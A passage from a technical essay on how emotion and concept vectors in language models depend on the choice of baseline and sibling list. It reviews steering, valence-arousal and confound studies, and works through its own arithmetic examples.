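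The cosine of 0.72 between child and parent is evidence for a large shared component, since four unrelated concepts would have a cosine of only 0.50 with their average. Reaching 0.72 requires siblings to resemble each other, with a pairwise cosine of roughly 0.4 if they are equally long. About half of a child's squared length then lies along the parent (0.72² is 0.52), compared with a quarter for unrelated concepts.

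### A pattern that word counts can produce

Nava and Wyart suggest that related concepts might have this geometry because words close together in WordNet's tree also tend to occur close together in text. For example, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism", after allowing for how common each word is. In their data for a small taxonomy of organisms, this association falls roughly exponentially, by a factor of about 3.4 with each step along the tree.

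They then built word vectors from this rule alone, without a language model. The main directions of variation separated the words into progressively finer groups. In the organism taxonomy, the first direction was common to all the words, the second divided plants from animals, and the next two divided birds from fish and flowers from trees. Both the vectors computed from real word counts and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, matched the predicted structure much better than shuffled words did. In the artificial vectors, the difference between child and parent was also nearly perpendicular to the parent.

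Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry can be useful to a model without having arisen for that reason. Their fitted rule can also be used to check the role of averaging. If the parent is the vector for its own word, such as "animal", the rule gives a cosine of −0.60 between child minus parent and the parent, instead of zero. Two siblings measured from that word have a cosine of +0.35, so even the sign changes. The near-perpendicular result appears when the parent's vector is computed from the words beneath it, as in the procedure of Park and colleagues.

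One-versus-rest subtraction cancels a shared component in the same way whatever its origin, but the origin affects how the removed component can be interpreted. Fear and anger, for example, may share a component because the model represents emotion in general, or because words for both appear in similar passages, such as those about quarrels or hospitals.

Interventions are better evidence that models separate the levels. Sakata and colleagues studied places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four Llama and Qwen models. For each domain and each depth in the hierarchy, they learned a linear map between the activations for a child and its parent, which they used to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Germany". Given the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model now gave Germany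 a higher probability than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, the swap worked in 67% of cases for places and 35% for research topics, with the other domains in between.

Their directions could also be wrong at one level and right at another. They placed Leping, a city in China, in India but also in Eastern Asia, which is correct, and they classified the dolphin as both a cetacean and a fish. Such errors suggest that information about the two levels is at least partly separate. The swaps don't show whether the higher level survives, because the test compares only the old parent with the new one and doesn't check that Paris is still in Europe.

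Sakata and colleagues also tested the average over a parent's children as the parent's direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline assigned children to the right parent in 29% to 47% of cases, depending on the domain, compared with 52% to 93% for the learned maps. It also changed the model's answer less often. They do not mention a subtraction, so the baseline resembles a raw class mean more than a one-versus-rest contrast. The result still shows that an average can capture a concept poorly even when the model represents that concept.

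### Six emotions as a neutral baseline

If emotions have a large shared component, the average emotion is not neutral. Wang and colleagues call their six-emotion average a neutral baseline and cite the success of their steering as evidence that it is neutral.

The steering test used a second set of 480 events, generated by the same procedure as the first. The researchers replaced the instruction naming an emotion with that emotion's vector, which they added at the last token of the input in layers 11 to 20. At each layer, the added vector was about 14% as long as the activation. GPT-4o-mini, with manual checks, judged that 91.22% of the replies expressed the intended emotion. Instructing the model to express the emotion instead succeeded 98.96% of the time.

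This is a good result for the vectors, but it can't support the claim about the baseline, because the vectors don't depend on it. After subtracting the baseline from each event and averaging over events, Wang and colleagues subtract the global mean. Suppose they had used some other baseline whose average over the events is *B*. The average for one emotion would then be *m*ₖ − *B*, the mean over the six would be *M* − *B*, and the difference between the two would be

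(*m*ₖ − *B*) − (*M* − *B*) = *m*ₖ − *M*

*B* drops out. If they had used the activations for truly neutral replies, or for unrelated text such as a cake recipe, they would have got the same six vectors and the same 91.22% (apart from a small effect of the few replies they discarded). The test therefore can't show whether the average is neutral.

Even without this cancellation, the inference would fail. The steering starts from an ordinary activation without an emotional instruction, roughly *b*, and adds a multiple of *d*ₖ. If the reply is fearful, the specific part was enough to make it fearful. The experiment would give the same result whether the shared component was zero or very large.

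Neutrality would be easy to test with the same materials. A seventh version of each event could instruct the model to reply in a matter-of-fact tone, with everything else unchanged, to give a neutral class mean *N*. If the average emotion is neutral, *M* − *N* should be small compared with the distances between the emotions. As a further check, if steering with *M* − *N* makes replies more emotional without consistently expressing a particular emotion, the average contains emotion that the subtraction removes.

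The average of the listed emotions may not be neutral, since anger, sadness, fear and disgust are all unpleasant and only happiness is clearly pleasant. The small-model vectors measured from neutral text also have a large common part, which is another reason for doubt, although some of it may come from other differences between the neutral texts and the stories.

### An emotion space shaped like a V

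Psychologists often place emotions on a map with two axes, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to excited). On older maps, the emotions form a circle around neutral. On many recent ones, they form a V with neutral at the bottom, because people tend to be more aroused when a feeling is strongly pleasant or unpleasant.

Emotions arranged in a circle average to neutral if the list covers the circle evenly, but emotions arranged in a V average to a state with more arousal than neutral. Suppose neutral is at (0, 0), joy at (1, 1) and anger at (−1, 1), where the first coordinate is valence and the second is arousal. The average of joy and anger is (0, 1), which has neutral valence but as much arousal as either emotion. Subtracting this average moves joy to (1, 0) and anger to (−1, 0), which removes the arousal they share.

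Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that emotions form a V in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with pleasant emotions on one arm, unpleasant emotions on the other, and neutral roughly where the arms meet. They asked each model to name the emotion in Reddit comments from GoEmotions and kept the activations for comments it classified correctly, which were 14% to 21% of the total. For every pair of categories, neutral included, they trained a classifier to separate their activations and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. The V appears in the two-dimensional map that best fits these distances.

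To check the maps, Choi and Weber compared them with human ratings of valence and arousal for the same words. The match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80. This supports the general layout more than the bend. To test for the bend, they used a method that measures distances along a curved surface. It preserved the emotions' neighbourhoods clearly better than the flat method only when both reduced the map to one dimension, as one would expect if the map were V-shaped. With two or more dimensions, the methods performed about equally well, and Choi and Weber describe the curvature as modest.

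The V could also be an artifact of measuring distance by accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so once two emotions are easy to tell apart, moving them further apart hardly changes the measured distance. Distances with such a ceiling can bend a straight line into an arch, which statisticians call the horseshoe effect. A straight scale from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant would then appear with neutral at the bend. Choi and Weber repeated the analysis with cosines between class means and again found emotions grouped by meaning and in line with the human ratings, which makes the layout more credible, but they don't report a separate test of the bend for those maps.

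They also discuss concurrent work by Sun and colleagues, who subtracted the activations for neutral text from those for emotional text in one Llama and two Qwen models and found an arrangement resembling the older circle. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is hard to say which shape is right. I don't think either map settles where neutral text lies relative to the average emotion, because neither shows the length of *M* − *N*, which measures this directly.

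### Steering directly or through neutral

If the space does bend at neutral, steering straight from anger to joy could push the model's activations into a region they never normally occupy, and its text might become incoherent. Choi and Weber tested whether going through neutral would help. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct the prompt "Write one sentence." and steered it towards joy or anger. In the direct condition, they added the classifier's direction from the opposite emotion to the target. In the neutral-first condition, they applied two directions in succession, first from the opposite emotion to neutral and then from neutral to the target. They used the same strength throughout and intervened at three of the model's 80 layers.

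Each of the four conditions produced 20 sentences. Three people rated all 80 without knowing which condition each sentence came from. They scored emotional tone from 1 (strongly negative) to 10 (strongly positive), and coherence on a scale where 10 meant fully natural prose.

| Condition | Tone | Coherence | Share of recognisable words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, direct | 7.88 | 8.68 | 100% |
| Joy, through neutral | 6.70 | 8.22 | 99% |
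| Anger, direct | 1.07 | 2.47 | 46% |
| Anger, through neutral | 1.08 | 2.40 | 53% |

Steering changed the tone in the intended direction every time, and the raters agreed closely. But the sentences steered towards anger were mostly garbled, and expletives made up about 40% of their recognisable words. The detour raised the share of recognisable words by 7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, but the raters didn't find the sentences any more coherent. It also made the joyful sentences somewhat less joyful. Choi and Weber call the result inconclusive.

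The design makes it hard to learn much about the shape of the space. "Write one sentence." is already a neutral prompt, so the model doesn't start at anger on its way to joy, and there is no bend to go around. The second condition may also not follow a different path, because if both directions are added at the same layers, the model receives only their sum. If the directions were differences between class means, that sum would equal the direct vector, since (*N* − anger) + (joy − *N*) = joy − anger. Choi and Weber used classifier directions scaled to length one, so their sum can differ from the direct vector. But on the simple V above, it would point the same way and be 1.41 times as long. The anger results were also so close to the bottom of the scale that a moderate benefit might not have shown up.

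### Removing neutral components and nothing else

A third option is to remove neutral components without subtracting siblings or a neutral mean. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* uses stories written by two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of Anthropic's 171 emotions, plus 40 neutral stories. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion, then removed the neutral components using Anthropic's 50% threshold, but without first subtracting the category mean.

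The resulting vector still contains *b*, *s* and *d*ₖ, except for whatever lies along the deleted directions. Principal component analysis normally measures variation around an average, so it finds how neutral stories differ from one another. What all neutral stories have in common doesn't vary, so the procedure won't necessarily remove it. The 171 vectors would probably give similar scores on any given text if each were used alone as a probe, because a large part of each is the same.

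This problem doesn't affect the study's main result. The researchers applied a second principal component analysis to the 171 vectors and compared its leading direction with human ratings of valence. The correlation peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, against 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This analysis also measures variation around an average, here that of the 171 emotions, so it subtracts the category mean automatically and gives the same result as if the researchers had subtracted it first. The correlations are therefore evidence about one-versus-rest contrasts, and they don't show that the uncentred vectors would work as probes or for steering.

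### Which baseline for which purpose

| What the researcher computes | What remains | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Class mean minus category or sibling mean | *d*ₖ | Telling emotions apart, comparing them, replacing one with another |
| Class mean minus the mean of matched neutral texts | *s* + *d*ₖ | Measuring or adding an emotion from a neutral starting point |
| Category mean minus the mean of matched neutral texts | *s* | Detecting whether a text is emotional at all |
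| Class mean with neutral components removed | Most of *b* + *s* + *d*ₖ | An intermediate step before one of the subtractions |

The category mean is the natural baseline for comparing emotions with one another, for example to test whether a model represents fear as closer to anger than to sadness. Without subtracting the mean, the shared component would make all three look alike, as it did for the 20 emotions in small models. The mean is also the natural baseline for sorting texts already known to be emotional.

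Most text in ordinary conversations contains no emotion, so a monitor for fear has to detect whether a text is emotional as well as which emotion it expresses. *s* can show whether emotion is present, and a one-versus-rest vector indicates which emotion the text leans towards if it has one. A sensible arrangement would be to score each text on *s* first and consult the one-versus-rest profile only if that score is high. Adding the two vectors gives the neutral-baseline vector. A score on that vector combines both kinds of evidence in one number but can't distinguish mild fear from strong emotion of another kind.

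In steering, the choice depends on where the model starts. To turn an angry reply into a fearful one, the difference between the two specific parts is enough, since the shared component is already there. If the reply starts out neutral, adding *d*ₖ alone gives *b* + *d*ₖ, whereas the model's activations on fearful text lie around *b* + *s* + *d*ₖ. The 91.22% that Wang and colleagues report suggests that strong enough steering works anyway. They didn't test whether including *s* would give the same effect with weaker steering and less damage to the text.

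Every row that uses neutral text depends on how well that text matches the emotional texts. Subtracting the mean of Anthropic's neutral chats from the means of its stories would leave the difference between a story and a chat in all 171 vectors, where it would look like a shared component of emotion. Sibling stories on the same topics avoid this problem, which is a good practical reason to use them even for someone who would prefer a neutral baseline. A neutral baseline would also avoid it if the same model wrote neutral stories on the same 100 topics.

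## How the list of siblings changes the direction

Subtracting siblings requires choosing which ones to subtract. The emotion lists in the studies so far range from six words to Anthropic's 171, and the choice can change the direction a lot. To take a new invented example, suppose an activation has three entries: one for whether the text is emotional at all, one for valence and one for arousal.

| Text | Emotional | Valence | Arousal |
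|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Calm | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Anger | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sadness | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who wants a direction for joy can subtract any of the other rows, or an average of several. Here are five possible vectors, with the score each text gets on them:

| Joy minus | Vector | Joy | Calm | Neutral | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
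| Calm | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Anger | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Anger and sadness | (0, 2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Calm, anger and sadness | (0, 4/3, 4/3) | 2.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 |
| Neutral | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Joy and calm differ only in arousal, so subtracting calm from joy gives a pure arousal vector, on which angry texts score as high as joyful ones. Subtracting anger instead gives a pure valence vector, on which calm and joyful texts score the same. Using both anger and sadness as the comparison set gives a vector that is mostly valence, because both siblings are unpleasant but only sadness is subdued. This vector ranks the texts in a plausible order, from joy at 3 down to sadness at −3. With all three siblings in the comparison set, valence and arousal count equally, and calm, angry and neutral texts all score zero.

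The first entry is zero in every vector that uses only emotional siblings. An advertisement for running shoes that is upbeat and energetic but describes nobody's feelings might have an activation of (0, 1, 1). On the vector from all three siblings, it would score 2.67, the same as joy. Adding more emotions to the list can't fix this, since they would all have a 1 in the first entry. Subtracting neutral text instead helps somewhat, because joy then scores 3 and the advertisement 2, but the advertisement still scores higher than calm and anger, which get 1 each.

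### Adding or removing a sibling

Take a category of *K* members with category mean *M*, and add a member whose class mean is *a*. The new category mean is

*M*′ = (*K* × *M* + *a*) / (*K* + 1) = *M* + (*a* − *M*) / (*K* + 1)

so the vector for an existing member *k* becomes

*m*ₖ − *M*′ = (*m*ₖ − *M*) − (*a* − *M*) / (*K* + 1)

The last term is the same for every *k*. Adding a sibling therefore shifts all the existing vectors by the same amount, away from the newcomer. If the list starts with joy, anger and sadness, adding calm has this effect:

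| Emotion | Vector without calm | Vector with calm |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | (0, 1.33, 0.67) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Anger | (0, −0.67, 0.67) | (0, −1, 1) |
| Sadness | (0, −0.67, −1.33) | (0, −1, −1) |

Every vector has moved by (0, −0.33, 0.33), so the difference between any two of them is the same as before. Some uses of the vectors therefore give the same results. A classifier that assigns each text to the nearest class mean, without rescaling, makes the same choices among joy, anger and sadness. So does one that picks the highest raw score, because all of a text's scores change by the same amount. Steering by subtracting the anger vector and adding the joy vector also has the same effect.

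Changing the list of siblings affects most other uses of the vectors. The cosine between anger and sadness goes from −0.32 to 0, and the one between joy and sadness from −0.8 to −1, although the angry, sad and joyful stories are the same. Steering with the joy vector alone now adds as much arousal as valence, whereas before it added half as much arousal as valence.

The list of siblings also affects threshold decisions and rescaled scores. A text at (1, 0.1, 1), perhaps about a supporter shouting through the last minute of a match her team is narrowly winning, has raw scores of 0.8 for joy and 0.6 for anger without calm on the list, and 1.1 and 0.9 with it. A detector that flags anger above 0.75 would therefore flag the text only when calm is on the list. If the researcher scales the vectors to length one, adding calm also changes which emotion scores higher, from anger (0.64, against 0.54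 for joy) to joy (0.78, against 0.64 for anger).

Removing a member reverses the shift. If the category has *K* members before the removal, every remaining vector moves by (*a* − *M*) / (*K* − 1), towards the member that has gone. (For vectors measured from the sibling mean, the factor of *K* / (*K* − 1) changes as well, but that affects only their length.)

Each new member has less influence as the list grows. Adding a seventh emotion shifts the vectors by a seventh of its distance from the old category mean, but adding a 172nd shifts them by only 0.6% of its distance. Adding several similar words at once has a larger effect. If *r* new members with average *A* join a list of *K* members with mean *M*, the vectors shift by *r* / (*K* + *r*) times the distance from *M* to *A*. Twenty more words for unpleasant states would therefore move Anthropic's category mean about 10% of the way towards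 the average of those words.

The same shift also turns a short vector more than a long one. In Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 27B, the shortest vectors belong to diffuse unpleasant states such as troubled, upset, distressed and bitter. These states lie closest to the average of the list, so their directions depend most on which other words are on it.

A researcher could also treat neutral text as another emotion in the list. With neutral as a fifth member, the joy vector becomes (0.2, 1, 1), which restores a fifth of the shared emotional component. In a list of 171 emotions, adding a single neutral class would restore less than 1% of it.

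### Near-synonyms on the list

It might seem that putting "scared" and "frightened" on the list would cancel part of what makes the vector for "afraid" mean fear. Exact duplicates don't do this. If the new member has the same class mean as the target, so that *a* = *m*, the target's vector becomes

(*m* − *M*) − (*m* − *M*) / (*K* + 1) = *K* / (*K* + 1) × (*m* − *M*)

Adding a duplicate of joy called "happiness" to the four emotions shortens the joy vector from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 0.8, 0.8) without changing its direction.

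The duplicate does turn some of the other vectors. Anger changes from (0, −1, 1) to (0, −1.2, 0.8), and its cosine with joy falls from 0 to −0.20. Joy and anger now look slightly opposed only because the list has two words for joy.

Real near-synonyms have nearly identical vectors. In Hollowell's data, the vector for "afraid" has a cosine of 0.987 with "scared", 0.983 with "frightened" and 0.933 with "terrified", and the cosine between "joyful" and "happy" is 0.977. The small difference between two such words is divided by *K* + 1 before it enters the target's vector, so it hardly matters on a long list.

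Large groups of related words still pull the category mean towards themselves. Hollowell used a clustering algorithm to sort the 171 vectors into ten families, as Anthropic had done. The largest family, low mood and depletion, has 32 members and the smallest, weary lethargy, has four, so the largest counts eight times as much in the average. This ratio partly reflects how many words English has for each kind of feeling and how many of them the researchers happened to list.

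One remedy would be to average within each family and then across families. However, this requires a definite set of families, and Hollowell found that the boundaries depend on the algorithm's random starting point. Over 50 runs, the agreement between two runs averaged 0.69, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement. Joy, anger and fear formed stable groups, but words such as infatuated, embarrassed and bored moved between families.

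### The midpoint of the valence axis

Hollowell also ran a principal component analysis on the 171 vectors. The first component runs from terrified, hysterical and frightened to optimistic, kind and cheerful. It accounts for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Anthropic's study. Both studies compared their first component with human ratings of pleasantness published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 words. The correlation was 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Hollowell resampled the 45 words, the 95% interval for Gemma ran from 0.54 to 0.85, so the gap between the models may be due to chance.

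In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the negative half of this axis. To find out whether the model or the word list causes the imbalance, Hollowell used regression to predict each word's position from its pleasantness rating, using a larger set of human ratings that covers 161 of the words. The median error was only 0.05 standard deviations, towards the positive side, so Hollowell concluded that the imbalance comes from the word list.

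I think the conclusion is right, but the median error is weak evidence for it. An ordinary regression fits an intercept, which makes the errors average zero. If Gemma placed every emotion further towards the negative end by the same amount, the intercept would absorb the shift and the errors would not change. Comparing counts is more informative. The human ratings alone predict that 101 of the 161 words will fall on the negative side, and only 88 do, so the imbalance in the word list is more than enough to explain the result.

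Another, simpler reason not to interpret the count as a fact about the model is that the zero point of the axis is the average of the list. The "negative half" therefore contains the words that are more unpleasant than average. If somebody added thirty words for misery, the average would move towards them, and some mildly unpleasant words would cross to the positive half.

The zero point also explains Hollowell's observation that the positive emotions are fewer but extend further out. The positions add up to zero, so the 78 emotions on the positive side must be, on average, 93/78, or about 1.2, times as far from zero as the 93 on the negative side.

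The uneven number of pleasant and unpleasant words may also affect the vectors' lengths, which rise with pleasantness (correlation 0.41). Before neutral components are removed, a vector's length is just the distance from the category mean, which lies closer to the side with more words. Hollowell instead interprets length as representational scale, or how strongly a vector responds. Measuring the lengths from a mean that weights pleasant and unpleasant words equally would show how much of the correlation remains.

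### Why the arousal axis comes and goes

The second component in Gemma has playful, outraged and indignant at one end and nostalgic, serene and depressed at the other. Its correlation with human ratings of arousal is 0.67, close to the 0.66 that Anthropic reports. But Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because it no longer lined up with the second component when he repeated the analysis on only the 45 words with ratings. The valence axis persisted when the size of the list changed.

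Shortening the list changes both the category mean and the vectors used to fit the components. The change of mean can't have moved the arousal axis, because principal component analysis centres the vectors automatically. If a researcher kept the old components and changed only the mean, every emotion would move along each axis by the same amount, and the correlations with human ratings would stay the same. So refitting the components must have moved the arousal axis. Hollowell's comparison supports this directly, since it uses the same 45 words and ratings both times and changes only the components.

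The invented example shows how removing one emotion and refitting can rotate an axis. Joy, calm, anger and sadness form a square with equal variance along valence and arousal, so either could equally well be the first component. Without calm, the remaining three emotions lie mostly along a diagonal from joy to sadness. The first component becomes an equal mixture of valence and arousal, running from "pleasant and energetic" to "unpleasant and listless", and accounts for 75% of the variance.

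In Gemma, the first component explains much more of the variance than any other, which helps to explain why valence is stable. The second and third explain similar amounts, 13.4% and 11.6%. When two components are this close, a modest change in the word list can reverse their order or mix them. Arousal appears to be spread over both. At the layer Hollowell used for the main analysis, the best combination of the two correlates at 0.75 with human arousal, compared with 0.67 for the second component alone. Five layers earlier, the figures are 0.71 and 0.41. Anthropic also found arousal in a mixture of the second and third components, and the mixture varied by layer.

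The size of the list may explain a disagreement between studies. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, computed neutral-baseline vectors for the 27 emotions in GoEmotions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Sun and colleagues also centred the vectors, which cancels the neutral baseline, so the baseline doesn't explain the disagreement.

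Hollowell tested the effect of list size by refitting the components on random sets of 27 emotions. Arousal moved off the second component in about two-thirds of the sets. Its median correlation with that component fell to 0.43, with the middle half of the sets between 0.19 and 0.65. Having only 27 words explains some of this spread, but small samples alone can't explain the drop. If the true correlation were still about 0.65 and only the sampling of words varied, the middle half should run from roughly 0.56 to 0.72.

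A short list needn't remove arousal from the vectors. Sun and colleagues combined several components with a regression and reached a correlation of 0.87 with arousal, and Hollowell reached 0.89 in a similar way. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the regression chooses the combination that best matches the ratings. When Sun and colleagues scored 44,728 single words on their arousal axis, the correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence. They attribute the difference to the lack of context, since it is hard to judge how exciting an isolated word is. But steering along the arousal axis raised the arousal of generated text by 0.50 on a five-point scale, with little change in valence.

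A long list doesn't guarantee an arousal axis either. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used all 171 words and still got weak correlations from one of its two sets of stories.

| Study | Emotions | First component and valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66, second component |
| Hollowell, Gemma 2 27B | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67, second component |
| Hollowell, random subsets | 27 | – | 0.43, second component (median) |
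| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | up to 0.89 | 0.54, best single component |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, stories by Gemma | 171 | 0.76 and 0.83 | 0.45 and 0.41, second component |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, stories by Apertus | 171 | 0.72 and 0.79 | 0.17 and 0.21, second component |

The last two rows give the peak across layers for Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, in that order. Both models read both sets of stories, and arousal showed up more strongly in both models for the stories Gemma wrote, so the difference comes from the stories and not from a model reading its own writing. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity. They used far fewer stories per emotion than Anthropic or Hollowell, so their class means are much noisier. They also report only the second component, and some of the missing arousal might be in the third.

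### Near and far siblings

A one-versus-rest vector is the average of the contrasts between the target and each sibling. In the valence-and-arousal example, joy minus calm is (0, 0, 2), joy minus anger is (0, 2, 0) and joy minus sadness is (0, 2, 2). Their average is (0, 4/3, 4/3), the same vector as before. A property that separates the target from every sibling keeps its full size in the average, while one that separates it from only one sibling in ten shrinks to a tenth of its size.

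Distant siblings influence the direction most because their contrasts are longest. The vectors for afraid and scared have a cosine of 0.987, so if they are equally long, the contrast between them is only 16% as long as either one. On a list of 171 words, scared therefore contributes very little to the vector for afraid, which mostly reflects how fear differs from states such as cheerfulness and serenity. Separating afraid from scared would require subtracting scared alone. Random differences between the two sets of stories would then matter about six times as much, relative to the vector's length, as they do for either word's own vector.

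The closest experimental evidence from language models concerns nouns. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) built vectors that steer a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". They gave the model lists of clues, as in a guessing game. For example, "money, finance, teller, account" points to "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" points to "treasury". The vector is the average activation for the bank lists minus the average for the treasury lists. The shared clues keep both sides on the same subject, much as Anthropic's shared topics do.

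For each of 15 target words, they built five such vectors, each with a different sibling. The siblings for "bank" were "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund". In the three cases they show ("bank", "clinic" and "guilt"), the cosines between each target's five vectors were around 0.3 to 0.4, so "bank, as opposed to treasury" and "bank, as opposed to lender" are clearly different directions.

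The positive cosines are less impressive than they look, because geometry alone can produce them. If the target and two siblings are all equally far apart, the directions from the siblings to the target have a cosine of 0.5 whatever the words mean. The observed values are somewhat lower, perhaps because the siblings are further from one another than from the target, or because each pair has its own clue lists, so the average for "bank" differs slightly across the five contrasts.

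The vector from treasury worked well when the unsteered model would have written "treasury". When it would have written "lender" or "branch", steering tended to produce yet another related word instead of "bank". Wang, Cowley and colleagues then averaged the five vectors for each target, which gives the contrast with the whole set. They had GPT-4o score sentence completions from 0 to 2 for how clearly they shifted to the target, and report these averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

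| Sentence leads towards | Vector from one sibling | Average of five vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The target | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| A sibling used to build the vector | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| A related word not used to build it | – | 0.59 |
| An unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The average did better on the first two kinds of sentence, with only a small increase in unwanted effects. The second row understates its advantage, because the single vector was tested only on sentences about its own sibling, while the average was tested on sentences about all five. But the average also uses five times as many clue lists, so some of the improvement may come from less noise.

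These results show that the choice of sibling matters, but they don't show whether near siblings make better vectors than distant ones, because all the siblings are near. The researchers took candidates from WordNet and had GPT-4o keep only words from the same domain that a player might confuse with the target.

In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) compared target classes with similar and less similar classes in an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each class, they decomposed the network's activations into ten visual concepts and measured how much each concept contributed to the difference between the target's score and the comparison class's score. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, several important concepts raised both scores, so their effects partly cancelled. With Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses with beagles less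 often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

For 12 targets, they then moved the comparison class step by step further from the target in WordNet's tree. At each step, they removed the two concepts that mattered most to the comparison and measured the change in the gap between the two classes and in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. The effect was more specific to the pair with a distant comparison class than with a near one, where removing the concepts also affected the evidence for "dog" in general.

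This only seems to contradict the arithmetic of subtraction, in which a near sibling removes what the two classes share. Visser and colleagues extract the beagle concepts before choosing a comparison class and use the comparison only to rank them, so a concept that mixes "dog" with "beagle" still mixes them after the ranking. Subtracting the average foxhound activation would instead create a new direction with most of "dog" removed.

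Their measure of specificity also tends to rise as the comparison class gets more distant from the target. It divides the change in the gap between the two classes by the sum of that change and the change in the broader contrast. Suppose removing a concept lowers the beagle's score by 3 and every other dog's by 2, and reduces the contrast between dogs and everything else by 2.5. Against a foxhound, the gap changes by 1 and the specificity is 1/3.5, or 0.29. Against a truck, whose score doesn't change, the gap changes by 3 and the specificity is 3/5.5, or 0.55. The same intervention looks almost twice as specific because the comparison class is no longer a dog.

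No published experiment on a language model seems to have varied only the closeness of the siblings while keeping the target, the texts and the number of siblings fixed. Hollowell's public data would make much of this experiment easy. Subtracting the average of any subset of the 171 raw vectors from the vector for afraid gives the contrast with that subset, because the category mean cancels. A researcher could therefore build versions from the ten nearest siblings, the ten most distant and ten random ones without extracting new vectors, and test all three on new texts. The version built from the nearest siblings should be better at separating fear from dread or nervousness, and the one built from the most distant siblings should be better at separating fear from contentment. It is harder to predict which would work best on text that contains no emotion, because all three leave out the component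 that the emotions share.

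## Confounds that survive the subtraction

Whichever siblings a researcher chooses, subtracting their average removes only what they have in common with the target. Suppose that a night-time setting adds the same pattern *g* to a story's activation whatever the emotion. If a share *q* of an emotion's stories take place at night, its class mean contains *q* × *g*, and the one-versus-rest vector for fear contains

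(*q* for fear − average *q* of the siblings) × *g*

The night-scene pattern *g* cancels if the same share of fear stories and other stories take place at night, even if that share is large. If 80% of the fear stories but only 20% of the others take place at night, the fear vector contains 0.6 × *g*, and a cheerful story about a night train will score too high for fear.

The other vectors are affected as well, because the fear stories are part of what the researcher subtracts from them. In the four-emotion example:

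| Vector | Its own stories at night | Its siblings' stories at night | Night pattern in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 80% | 20% | +0.6 |
| Anger, sadness and joy (each) | 20% | 40% | −0.2 |

A joyful story about fireworks would score lower on joy because of how the fear stories were written. With a list of 171 emotions, this effect shrinks to about −0.004.

Unequal shares can arise by chance. If 30% of all stories take place at night, the share among nine stories will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and the share among 1,200 by about 1.3. More stories solve that problem, but they don't help if the writer associates fear with darkness. Anthropic's crossed design fixes the topic of each story, but not the hour, the weather or sentence length. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

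Researchers have tried to remove such confounds after the subtraction, mostly by measuring how texts vary. They treat a direction as suspect if texts differ a lot along it for reasons unrelated to the target, and they shrink or delete the vector's component along that direction. The methods differ in which texts they use to measure the variation.

### Removing what varies in neutral text

The last step of Anthropic's recipe, neutral-component removal, uses the variation among neutral texts to choose which directions to project out of a vector. This projection can shorten the vector but not lengthen it, and repeating it has no further effect.

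On Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell removed 18% of the raw vectors' variance in this way. Deleting 100 random directions from a space of 4,608 dimensions would remove about 2%, so the raw emotion vectors seem to overlap with neutral variation much more than expected by chance. Hollowell's neutral texts were 500 conversations with an AI assistant, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote on the same 100 topics as the stories.

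The deletion made little difference to the one result reported for both versions, the correlation between a vector's length and its emotion's pleasantness, which was 0.37 before and 0.41 after. It also made little difference in Anthropic's study, apart from reducing some of the token-to-token fluctuation in scores.

Khan and colleagues, who tested each vector on 879 held-out Reddit comments, found a much larger effect. Cleaning raised the AUROC (chance is 0.5), averaged over layers and emotions, from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller Qwen model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one.

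The single direction that dominates neutral text in these models (99.74% of the variance at the layer chosen for the smaller one) can explain such a jump. If an emotion vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with that direction, the direction contributes 0.01 × 99.74, or about 1.0, to the variance of the scores, while all other directions together contribute at most 0.26. At least 79% of the variation in the emotion score would then come from a direction that also varies in neutral text.

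A one-versus-rest direction could reflect text length if the texts for one concept are shorter or longer than those for the others. In many language models, the first token has a far larger activation than the rest, so it affects the average over a five-word comment more than the average over a fifty-word one. Correlating the texts' scores on the direction with their token counts would test this.

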